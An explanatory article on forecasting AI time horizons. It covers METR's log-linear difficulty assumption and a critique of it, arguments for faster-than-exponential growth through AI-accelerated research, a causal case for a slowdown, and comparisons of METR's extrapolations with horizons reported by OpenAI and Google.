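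METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes people. In October 2026 two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by estimating how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models. They found that it holds over most of the range, but that difficulty is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

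They tested their method by leaving out whole families of related tasks and predicting the models' success on them. The method did better than their baseline, a variant of METR's method, on all 12 of their scores. This is a hold-out test across tasks, not a hindcast, because it does not use the release dates. They explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth.

Their finding still matters for the choice of curve. The horizons that changed most were between 2 and 15 minutes. All three GPT-4 versions in the eight-model hindcast fall in that range, and the upward bend in that fit depends heavily on them. They also warn that tasks longer than those now available may not follow the same straight line. If difficulty levelled off again beyond a day, horizons would shoot up while the models improved at the same steady pace. If it rose more steeply, horizons would appear to reach a plateau. In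 either case, the fitted curve would partly reflect the properties of the scale.

### Reasons to expect acceleration apart from fit

Kwa describes one argument for faster-than-exponential growth that comes from the definition of time horizon rather than from how well a curve fits. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

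The argument does not give a date. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, which is 3.6 months divided by that percentage. The horizon becomes infinite after 3 years if each doubling is 10% quicker, after 6 years at 5%, and after 15 years at 2%. To tell 10% from 2%, a forecaster would have to detect that the sixth doubling took 2.1 months rather than 3.3, using horizon estimates that are each uncertain by about a whole doubling. Kwa reports the same sensitivity in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where changing one such parameter can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

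The other argument is that if AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, progress should speed up as they improve. Evidence for this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave METR access to internal data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

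A one-off doubling of speed would produce a broken line. Growth faster than exponential requires each speed-up to lead to further speed-ups. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson sees strong new evidence for the first step and some for the third. The second step is the weakest, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. A doubling of speed without hitting that limit rules out the strictest version of the objection, but the limit could still apply later. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends mostly on the compounding, and there is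 no earlier period of AI-driven research from which to estimate how strong it is.

There is also a causal argument for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending made up a sizable share of all computing costs and could no longer grow so much faster than the total. The November figure of one doubling every 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

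Forecasts published in advance have so far produced evidence against both sides. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve for the horizon at 80% reliability. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum commenter discussing GPT-5 pointed out that this curve predicted four hours for the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August. However, Mowshowitz thinks the measured speed-up of research is several months ahead of the same scenario.

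AI's performance at work may follow a different curve from its performance on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, which is often not true of a company's everyday work. Even a curve that forecasts METR's horizon correctly could therefore be a poor guide to when AI will take over a given job.
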